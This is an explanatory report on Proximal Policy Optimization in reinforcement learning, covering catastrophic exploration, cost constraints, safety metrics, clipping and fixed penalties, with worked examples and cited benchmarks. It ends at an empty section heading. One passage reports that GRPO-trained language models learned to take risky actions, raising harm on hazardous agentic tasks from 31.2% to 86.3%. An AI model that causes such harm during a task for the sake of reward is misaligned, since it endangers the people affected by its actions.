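# Proximal Policy Optimization with safety penalties and action blocking

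## The problem of catastrophic exploration and how it is measured

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions, including bad ones, and receiving numerical rewards for the results. In a video game a bad action loses a few points, but a robot arm or a power-grid controller can injure someone or wreck equipment before it has learned anything. To reduce this risk, engineers who train with PPO commonly penalise unsafe behaviour, so that the algorithm learns to avoid it, or add a layer between the program and the world that blocks unsafe actions. A penalty takes effect only after an unsafe event has happened, while a blocking layer can prevent the event if it recognises the danger.

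### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent, which is the program that chooses, and an environment, which is everything the choices affect. At each step the agent observes the current state (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and the positions of nearby obstacles), picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point such as a fall, a finished task or a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most of the theory uses a discounted return,

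G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its face value.

The agent starts without knowing which actions are good, so it has to sample them, compare the returns and make the actions that did better more likely. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent (one that, like PPO, learns without building a model of its environment) will therefore not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result.

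The usual workaround is to train in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. In the 2026 study *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, methods that trained entirely inside a learned simulator took no unsafe steps in the environment itself. A strong standard algorithm that trained directly in the environment took roughly 50,000 steps on forbidden grass before it reached its best return, and its final policy still sometimes strayed onto the grass. But good simulators are not always available. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected that the difficulty of simulating people and very complex systems would push training into the real world.

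*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which. Trying an action risks permanently low reward, and holding back may forgo the high reward, so no algorithm can guarantee high reward. Most algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without this assumption an algorithm, in general, either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the requests can become rare over time if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. An agent that is to avoid every catastrophe must therefore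 learn about danger from a designer's rule, a human overseer, a simulator or earlier data rather than from its own trials.

### Catastrophes and ordinary costs

In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it should not happen even once during training. Saunders and colleagues reserve the word for actions that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as something that cannot be repaired. For example, a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Cost is a broader term for a signal, separate from reward, that records unsafe events of any severity. In most experiments it is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Small scrapes and brief speeding are ordinary costs, which an agent can offset by having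 fewer of them later.

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it can favour an action that occasionally ends in disaster if the usual reward is high enough. *TAP* (Dong, Shi et al., 2026) showed this with GRPO, a relative of PPO for training language models. Given a choice between a safe option and a risky one that usually gave a higher reward but ended in catastrophe with probability 0.1, GRPO learned to take the risk. When the risky option never gave the higher reward, GRPO learned to choose the safe one. The same pattern appeared in language models that carried out tasks with a hidden hazard. On one benchmark, GRPO training raised a model's completion rate on hazard-free episodes from 64.8% to 85.9%, but also raised the share of hazardous episodes in which the model caused harm from 31.2% to 86.3%.

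### The three-action example

In a small example problem with a single state, each episode lasts ten steps, and the agent picks one of three actions at each step.

| Action | Reward | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% |
| B | 3 | 10% |
| C | 0 | 100% |

A catastrophe has cost 1. To keep the sums simple, it neither changes the reward nor ends the episode, and there is no discounting.

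An untrained policy tends to spread its choices fairly evenly. If it picks each action with probability 1/3, the chance of a catastrophe on any step is

(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 0.367

or about 37%. An episode then contains 3.67 catastrophes on average, and only about one episode in a hundred has none. PPO collects a batch of experience before it changes the policy at all, so a first batch of 1,000 steps would include some 367 catastrophes.

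The agent soon learns to avoid C, which gives no reward. B is harder to learn to avoid because it gives the most reward and rarely causes a catastrophe. An agent that tries B ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the agent maximises reward alone, it ends up choosing B at every step, receiving a reward of 30 and causing one catastrophe per episode on average.

### Expected-cost limits and never-violate rules

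The standard way to write safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem with a cost signal beside the reward. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected total cost per episode. The task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit, a number that the designer chooses. Ray and colleagues proposed this as the main formalism for safe exploration, arguing that a designer should specify what the agent must achieve separately from what it must avoid.

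A limit on expected cost permits violations. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, a policy counts as safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. Where each unsafe step costs 1, such a policy can take 24 unsafe steps in every episode. The violations can also be concentrated in a few episodes. With a limit of 1, a policy complies if it has 99 episodes without violations and then one with 100 unsafe steps. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) had self-driving cars in mind when they objected, in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, that a constraint on the average allows dangerous behaviour in situations the policy rarely meets.

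Suppose the designer of the three-action example sets d = 0.5. A policy that chooses B with probability p, and A otherwise, has an expected cost of 10 × 0.1 × p = p per episode. The optimal policy for the CMDP therefore picks B half the time. It earns 20 per episode, and about 40% of its episodes contain a catastrophe (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

The alternative is a rule that no unsafe step may ever occur. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write such rules as

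P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every step t

where c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and ξ is the most that a single step may cost. Setting ξ = 0 forbids every unsafe step. In the three-action example only A survives this rule, and the return falls from 20 to 10.

Some designers limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. An expected-cost limit can enforce this, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.05, at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. But *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two limits are not equivalent. For example, a policy that spends ten steps in unsafe states in 1% of episodes, and none in the rest, averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. That is twice the expected-cost limit of 0.05,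 although 99% of its episodes are safe.

When the cost limit d is 0, the CMDP constraint is equivalent in theory to the never-violate rule, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But a learning algorithm has to estimate that average from samples, and only violations produce samples with a nonzero cost.

### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

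Training produces a long series of policies, and a safety requirement may apply to all of them or only to the last. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four constrained methods on a task where a simulated humanoid had to move forward under a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make the stricter requirement part of the problem. They argue that low reward is tolerable during learning, but that the policy πₙ the agent uses in episode n must satisfy C(πₙ) ≤ d for every n. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the requirement to any auxiliary policy that the algorithm runs only to gather data. In their experiments, a method that met this standard stayed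 within the limits throughout. A baseline with self-adjusting penalties repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best achievable reward.

Even these definitions constrain an expected cost, so a run can satisfy them throughout and still contain individual unsafe steps. To rule out catastrophes, a requirement has to both cover every policy in the run and forbid every violation.

An agent can also be safe during training but unsafe afterwards. A blocking layer may prevent every safety violation during training while the policy continues to propose dangerous actions, so the policy is unsafe if deployed without the layer.

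### Where a designer can add safety

A designer can intervene in three places. The simplest is the reward, where the designer subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The second is the objective that the algorithm optimises, where cost enters as a separate quantity, for example with a penalty weight that rises whenever cost is over the limit. The third is the action itself. A blocker is any layer that prevents an unsafe action from reaching the environment, either by removing it from the available actions before the policy chooses or by changing it afterwards.

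Changes to the reward or the objective affect behaviour only as the agent learns from experience, so without prior knowledge they cannot prevent the first catastrophe, whereas a blocker can if it recognises the action in time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that overrides the policy whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. It also warns that designers will find it harder to foresee every possible catastrophe as agents take on more complex work. The two approaches are easy to combine. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a human replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one and also penalises the agent for proposing the catastrophic action.

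### Measures of reward and safety

Six measures cover most of what experiments report.

| Measure | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Average total reward per episode | Finished policy |
| Final cost | Average total cost per episode, for comparison with d | Finished policy |
| Cost rate | All cost during training, divided by all training steps | Training |
| Cumulative violation | Average excess of episode cost over d during training, divided by d | Training |
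| Count of catastrophes | Total number from the first training step onwards | Training |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which a blocker changes the action | Training or finished policy |

These measures can differ sharply for the same run. In a 1,000-episode run of the three-action example with d = 0.5, a policy might choose uniformly for the first 100 episodes and always choose A after that. Its final reward is 10 and its final cost is 0, yet the run contains about 367 catastrophes.

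The cost rate is 367 / 10,000, or about 0.037 per step, which is 0.37 per episode and under the limit. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate because a lower rate directly means that fewer unsafe things happened. They concede that averaging over a long run can hide a bad beginning, and that a run with highly variable costs can have the same rate as a steady one. Cumulative violation, which Tomilin and colleagues use, does reflect the bad beginning. The first 100 episodes exceeded the limit by about 3.17 each, so the average overshoot across the run is 0.317, or 63% of d. But this measure does not count costs below the limit. A policy with an expected cost of 0.49 in every episode would score zero and cause about 490 catastrophes, more than the run that began badly.

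The first figure to look at is the total number of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophic and plotted how many the agents caused while learning. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 in every game.

When a blocker is present, the count should be reported with the intervention rate. Suppose a blocker had replaced every B and C with A in the imagined run, and the policy had learned at the same pace. The count would be zero. The blocker would have changed two thirds of the actions in the first 100 episodes and none after that, an intervention rate of 6.7% over the run. A rate still near 67% at the end would mean that the policy had learned nothing about the danger and depended entirely on the blocker. A high rate can also come from a blocker that stops harmless actions. For Pong, one of their games, Saunders and colleagues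 report a related figure, the long-run rate at which agents attempt catastrophes.

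## How PPO updates a policy

PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, uses it to improve the policy, then discards the batch and repeats. This makes it an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from data gathered by the current policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state.

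The difficulty is choosing how far to change the policy in one update. A batch shows what happens under the old policy, so it becomes less informative as the new policy diverges from the old one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proved that expected return cannot fall if each update maximises the predicted return minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theory sets the penalty weight at 39,600 times the largest advantage, which permits only tiny steps. TRPO therefore caps the average KL divergence instead. Enforcing the cap takes a computationally demanding second-order calculation, which uses the curvature of the objective as well as its slope, whereas PPO needs only the slope.

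### Collecting a batch

In the original PPO experiments, a batch for a simulated robot was 2,048 steps long. For Atari games, PPO ran eight copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each. PPO explores by drawing an action at random from the policy's probabilities at every step. The program then records the state, the action, the action's probability and the reward.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that OpenAI's reference code starts the last layer of the policy network with very small weights, so an untrained policy gives all actions nearly equal probability. The uniform policy is therefore a realistic starting point for the three-action example.

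For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The standard deviation is a separate parameter that starts at 1 and does not depend on the state, so a robot's movements vary randomly as much beside a cliff edge as on open ground.

### Estimating advantages

To estimate advantages, PPO trains a value network, which predicts the return V(s) that the policy will collect from state s onwards. Comparing its predictions at successive steps gives an error for each step:

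δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the network predicts a return of 10 for the current state, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the network predicts a return of 7 for the next state. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 7 − 10 = −2.07, so the step went worse than expected.

One error is a crude estimate, because the effects of an action may appear later. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as a weighted sum of the current and later errors:

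Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat on Â marks an estimate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the next error in the example is +0.5 and the rest are zero, then λ = 0.95 gives an advantage of −2.07 + 0.9405 × 0.5 ≈ −1.60. Setting λ = 0 keeps only the first error, so the estimate varies little but is misleading if the value network is wrong. Setting λ = 1 gives the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ), which is right on average even with a bad value network but varies a lot between episodes. PPO stops the sum at the end of the batch and uses the value network's last prediction to estimate the rewards after that.

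The choice of λ affects how much a delayed harm lowers the estimated advantage of the action that caused it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 50 steps later has a weight of about 5%. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast, crashes 50 steps later and loses reward. Early in training, the crash does little to lower the advantage of entering the bend at that speed. Once the value network has learned to predict such crashes, its prediction drops as soon as the car enters the bend, which makes the error at that step negative.

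In the three-action example, a choice has no effect on later steps, so an action's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. For a policy that chooses uniformly, the average is 4/3, so the advantages are −1/3 for A, +5/3 for B and −4/3 for C. PPO's first update therefore makes B more likely and makes A, the only safe action, less likely.

### Normalising advantages

PPO randomly divides the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. The reference code first normalises the advantages within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The three advantages above become −0.27, +1.34 and −1.07. Normalising keeps updates at a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards.

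Normalising advantages within a minibatch also means that one extreme outcome changes the weight of every other sample. For example, if a minibatch of 64 samples has 32 with an advantage of +1, 31 with −1 and one with −50, normalisation changes these values to +0.28, −0.04 and −7.8. The gap between ordinary good and bad actions shrinks from 2 to 0.32.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks to compare over 50 implementation choices. They found that normalising advantages within each minibatch had little effect on performance. They measured performance by reward, however, and the result could differ on a task with rare events that carry large penalties.

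### The probability ratio and the clip

PPO measures how far the policy has moved with the probability ratio,

ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.20 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.28, the ratio is 1.4. An algorithm could simply maximise the average of ρₜÂₜ, but over repeated passes through the same batch this tends to produce destructively large changes. PPO maximises a clipped version instead:

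L_clip = average of min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the action's probability |
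| −2 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

The gradient is zero when a good action's ratio is above 1.2 or a bad action's ratio is below 0.8. In both cases the action's probability has already changed by more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours, and changing it further doesn't improve the objective. If a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects the mistake.

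Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the clip has no effect on the first gradient step, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The clip starts to have an effect as PPO reuses the batch. In the robot experiments, PPO made ten passes over each batch in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps. It then discarded the batch and collected a new one with the updated policy. A run of one million steps has about 488 of these iterations.

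### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

The original paper also describes a variant that replaces the clip with a penalty on KL divergence. It maximises

average of ( ρₜÂₜ − β KL(π_old, π_new) )

where β is the penalty weight. In the adaptive version, the designer picks a target for the divergence. After each update, PPO doubles β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halves it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, the thresholds are 0.015 and about 0.0067. For comparison, cutting C from 33.3% to 26.7% in the three-action example and sharing the difference equally between A and B gives a divergence of about 0.011.

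Schulman and colleagues compared these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the best result on each task.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |

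The clipped version did best and became the standard, and "PPO" normally means that version.

Policy gradient training tends to make a policy more and more certain of its choices, sometimes before it has tried the alternatives properly. To counter this, PPO can add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is:

S = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A uniform choice among three actions has an entropy of about 1.10, and a policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0. The full objective adds the bonus and subtracts the value network's squared prediction error:

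L = L_clip − c₁(V(s) − V_target)² + c₂S

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each term. The Atari experiments used c₂ = 0.01, and the comparison on robot tasks used no entropy bonus.

The entropy bonus rewards randomness whether the extra actions are harmless or dangerous. If the agent in the three-action example maximises its average reward per step plus c₂ times its entropy, its best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward / c₂). With c₂ = 0.01, the probability of C is practically zero. With a much larger bonus, c₂ = 0.5, it is 0.24%, or about five catastrophes from C in every batch of 2,048 steps throughout training.

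### Why "proximal" does not mean safe

"Proximal" refers to keeping the new policy close to the old one. The clip does not depend on cost, so it limits changes towards danger and changes away from it in the same way. Suppose an agent in the three-action example chooses between A and B with equal probability, which puts it at the cost limit of 0.5 catastrophes per episode. Raising the probability of B from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2, which is within the clip range, but the new policy causes 0.6 catastrophes per episode and breaks the limit. PPO treats this as an improvement because the average return rises from 20 to 22.

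The clip can also slow the unlearning of a dangerous action. If each update cuts the probability of C by a fifth, C falls from 33.3% to 26.7% after one update and to 21.3% after two. It takes 16 updates to get below 1%. With 2,048 steps per batch, the number of times the agent picks C along the way is

2,048 × 1/3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁵) ≈ 3,300

and every one of those choices is a catastrophe. With ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives 34 updates and about 6,600 choices of C. With ε = 0.4, it gives 7 updates and about 1,700. The severity of the catastrophe does not enter into it, since a fifth is a fifth however large the negative advantage.

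A sample's ratio can move past the clip limit, which this calculation ignores. Once the ratio leaves the clip range in the favoured direction, the sample's gradient becomes zero, but nothing pulls the ratio back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this missing corrective gradient as one reason PPO often needs extra safeguards, such as stopping an update early. A single large step can carry a ratio well past the limit. The samples also share one network, so gradients from other samples can push the ratio further out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows when this happens and notes that ratios above 4 occur in practice. In the three-action example, making B more likely also takes probability away from C, so a real run could abandon C in far fewer than 16 updates.

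Engstrom and colleagues measured both kinds of distance while training a simulated humanoid, and found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clip limit while the average KL divergence stayed small. PPO can therefore keep the average change in the policy modest while sharply changing the probability of a particular action in a particular state. This is a problem for safety because one badly chosen action may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) suggests adding a KL term to the objective to keep the new policy closer to the old one. That would limit the movement more reliably, but it would not distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones.

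### What affects exploration

Engstrom and colleagues also found that small details of the code can matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. These details include scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and how the network's initial weights are chosen. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, PPO scored 3,292 with the details and 2,735 without them. TRPO scored 3,050 with similar details and 2,791 without. PPO with tuned details but no clip scored 2,867, higher than clipped PPO without the details. A fair test of a safety method therefore has to use the same details in both the method and the baseline, or the details may account for the difference in results.

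PPO's reference code also changes rewards before the agent learns from them, which can alter what the agent learns about danger. For robot tasks, the code rescales rewards and then clips them, usually to the range from −10 to 10. For Atari games, it keeps only the sign of each reward. If a designer subtracts a penalty before the code takes the sign, totals of −1 and −100 both become −1.

The clip range affects which actions the policy keeps trying. Because the clip limits the ratio of new to old probability, a common action can gain more probability in one update than a rare one. With ε = 0.2, an action at 60% can gain 12 percentage points within the clip range, while an action at 20% can gain only 4. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) show in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* that this can leave PPO stuck on a suboptimal action. In their example, three actions have rewards of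 1, 0.5 and −50, and the starting policy picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In a simplified PPO where each update moves the chosen action to the edge of the clip range, the expected probability of the best action falls from 20% to 17.6% after one update and to about 0.1% after six. The agent is likely to settle on the second-best action because it started out choosing that action more often. In repeated trials of this problem and a continuous version with random starting policies, about 30% of runs got stuck.

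Wang and colleagues address this by widening the clip range for actions that the old policy rarely chose, which improved both final performance and learning speed on several benchmarks. In a dangerous environment, the wider range lets PPO drop an unlikely bad action faster, but it also lets PPO adopt an action after only a few lucky trials, before a rare catastrophe has occurred.

When PPO and GRPO train language models, where the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), they often suffer from entropy collapse, in which the model becomes almost certain of each token and stops exploring. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two clipping limits affect entropy differently. Clipping at the upper limit, which restricts updates that would make good tokens more likely, reduces entropy, while clipping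 at the lower limit, which restricts updates that would make bad tokens less likely, increases it. A designer who wants more exploration can therefore raise the upper limit or tighten the lower one.

Experiments with GRPO fit this account. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an upper setting of 0.2 led to a steady fall in entropy and poor results on programming problems, while 0.28 prevented the collapse and greatly improved accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the lower setting. Entropy rose throughout training at 0.1 and fell rapidly towards zero at 0.2 or more. Both hurt mathematical performance, which was best when entropy stayed within a stable range. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses a higher upper limit for unlikely tokens and a lower one for likely tokens, much like Wang and colleagues' remedy.

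These results may not apply to robots. Park and colleagues show that the direction of the effect depends on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens. An untrained robot policy does not concentrate its probability this way. More entropy also has drawbacks as well as benefits when some actions are dangerous. Tightening the lower limit increases exploration in language models, but in the calculation above it doubled the number of updates needed to abandon C. The section on comparisons discusses evidence from the CRAX benchmark on clip range in safe variants of PPO.

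The evidence for the entropy bonus is weaker. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no sign that it improved performance on continuous control tasks. An engineer working on such a task can start without it, which removes one source of deliberately random actions.

### Why safe variants build on PPO

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. PPO is easy to modify because its objective is a sum of terms that ordinary gradient methods can optimise. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, train a second value network to predict cost, or add a term to the objective without changing the rest of the code. Modifying TRPO takes more care because each change must also fit its second-order calculation. A blocker can be placed between the policy and the environment, but PPO then needs a rule for computing the probability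 ratio when the blocker changes an action.

PPO also suits parallel simulation, because one learner can collect data from many copies of an environment at once without waiting for episodes to finish. The ICLR Blog Track post cites Brax, a robotics simulator in which PPO ran 2,048 copies for 20 steps at a time, or 40,960 steps per batch, and trained a workable agent in about a minute. At the rates in the three-action example, an untrained policy would cause about 15,000 catastrophes in the first batch, but in a simulator these would waste only a little computing time.

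PPO's main drawback outside a simulator is its need for fresh data. It uses the record of a catastrophe for one round of updates and then deletes it, whereas other algorithms keep old experience and learn from it repeatedly. In the original Atari comparison, PPO had the higher average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 games, but ACER, which replays stored experience, had the better final performance in 28. Once a PPO policy has learned to avoid a dangerous action, it no longer trains on the examples that taught it to do so. If later updates make the action more likely again, PPO can correct the mistake only after the policy takes the action and the consequences recur.

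Training can require a lot of experience even when learning goes well. Schulman and colleagues used TRPO with generalised advantage estimation to train simulated two-legged robots, which took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time. A physical robot trained the same way would fall over often in the early part of that period.

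## A fixed penalty for unsafe steps

A fixed penalty, the simplest way to add safety to PPO, changes only the reward. PPO learns from

r′ₜ = rₜ − p cₜ

where cₜ is the cost of step t and p is the penalty, which the designer chooses before training and never changes. Benchmark studies call this method PPOCost, a name that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. Designers can penalise invalid moves in games and actions that trigger a blocker in the same way, as later sections discuss.

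### The break-even penalty

In the three-action example, A never causes a catastrophe, so its reward stays at 1. B loses p in one step out of ten and averages 3 − 0.1p, while C averages −p. A beats B when

1 > 3 − 0.1p, or p > 20

With p = 19, the agent's best policy is still to pick B at every step, which causes as many catastrophes as having no penalty. With p = 21, the best policy is to pick A at every step, which causes none. Under a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy picks B half the time. No value of p makes PPO learn that policy, because at p = 20 every mixture of A and B scores the same.

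More generally, if a risky action yields g more reward than a safe one and causes a catastrophe with probability q, the break-even penalty is g/q. The designer has to know g and q in advance to calculate it. The rarer the catastrophe, the larger the penalty has to be. If B caused a catastrophe once in a million steps, p would have to exceed 2 million.

### What a large penalty does to the advantages

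Normalising the advantages limits the effect of a huge penalty. With p = 100, the average rewards of A, B and C are 1, −7 and −100. Under a uniform policy their mean is −35.3 and their standard deviation is 45.8, which gives the third row of this table.

| Penalty | Normalised advantage of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 | +1.34 | −1.07 |
| 20 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 100 | +0.79 | +0.62 | −1.41 |
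| 1,000 | +0.81 | +0.60 | −1.41 |

At p = 100, the update makes C much less likely and both A and B more likely, but it barely separates A from B. A larger penalty hardly helps, because the gap between their advantages never exceeds about 0.22. The gap widens only when the policy has nearly stopped choosing C. If it then picks A and B equally often, their advantages are +1 and −1.

These figures use expected rewards, but PPO learns from individual samples. Nine out of ten samples of B contain no catastrophe. When the policy picks A and B equally often and p = 100, the normalised advantage is +0.19 for a sample of A, +0.28 for a harmless sample of B and −4.35 for a catastrophic one. Most samples of B therefore reinforce B more than samples of A reinforce A, and PPO learns to avoid B only because of the occasional catastrophe.

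### When no sample contains a catastrophe

There is a 12% chance that twenty trials of B contain no catastrophe (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). When that happens, a penalty of a million produces the same update as a penalty of 20, and B looks like the best action.

A large batch makes this unlikely in the example, since a uniform policy picks B about 683 times in 2,048 steps. But if B caused a catastrophe only once in every 10,000 times it was picked, a batch of that size would have a 93% chance of containing no catastrophe from B.

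Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the same problem for cars. They suppose an episode normally scores between −1 and 1, and one with an accident scores −r. Keeping the accident probability down to q requires r to be much larger than 1/q, and the variance of the return is then roughly qr². For an accident probability of one in a billion, a penalty of ten billion gives a variance of about 100 billion, although the scores of ordinary episodes differ by at most 2. The learner also needs about 1/q episodes on average to encounter an accident.

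Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a policy gradient method other than PPO, but the problem comes from the returns, so it affects PPO too. They concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learning process. In their design, the learned policy makes decisions such as whether to overtake or give way, and a planner that does not learn keeps the car's path within the limits.

### Too small and too large

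In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested PPO with four penalties on six tasks built on the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to the cost. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies, and each neutral character it kills adds 1 to the cost. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave, and the cost is the damage it takes from falls. The rewards in the table exclude the penalty.

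| Penalty | Remedy Rush: reward / cost | Collateral Damage: reward / cost | Precipice Plunge: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 109.6 / 41.3 | 609.7 / 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 441.6 / 399.1 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 196.9 / 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.03 | 30.4 / 8.6 | 203.5 / 1.2 |

A penalty of 2 was so large in Remedy Rush that the agent stopped collecting anything, but in Collateral Damage the agent still killed more than eight neutral characters per episode. In Precipice Plunge, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly changed the cost, but raising it to 1 nearly eliminated the cost. This resembles the sudden switch from B to A in the three-action example. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that manual tuning can produce many trade-offs between reward and cost but cannot reliably meet a given cost limit.

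Two 2026 studies also include fixed penalties. The CRAX benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues uses a penalty of 1, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* tries penalties from 0.1 to 1. The section on comparisons covers both.

A large penalty can stop an untrained agent from exploring, because the agent meets danger more often than success. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used PPO to train simulated drivers, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Suppose a car that drives at random reaches its goal in 5% of episodes and collides once in 80% of them. It scores 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.55 on average, while a parked car scores 0. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that such agents may freeze, because PPO makes accelerating less likely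 before they have learned where it leads.

They recommend an entropy bonus large enough to make agents explore and reach some goals early in training. Their own agents learned to drive despite the penalties. In 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, 99.8% of the agents reached their goals and 0.4% collided.

### Fixed penalties or separate constraints

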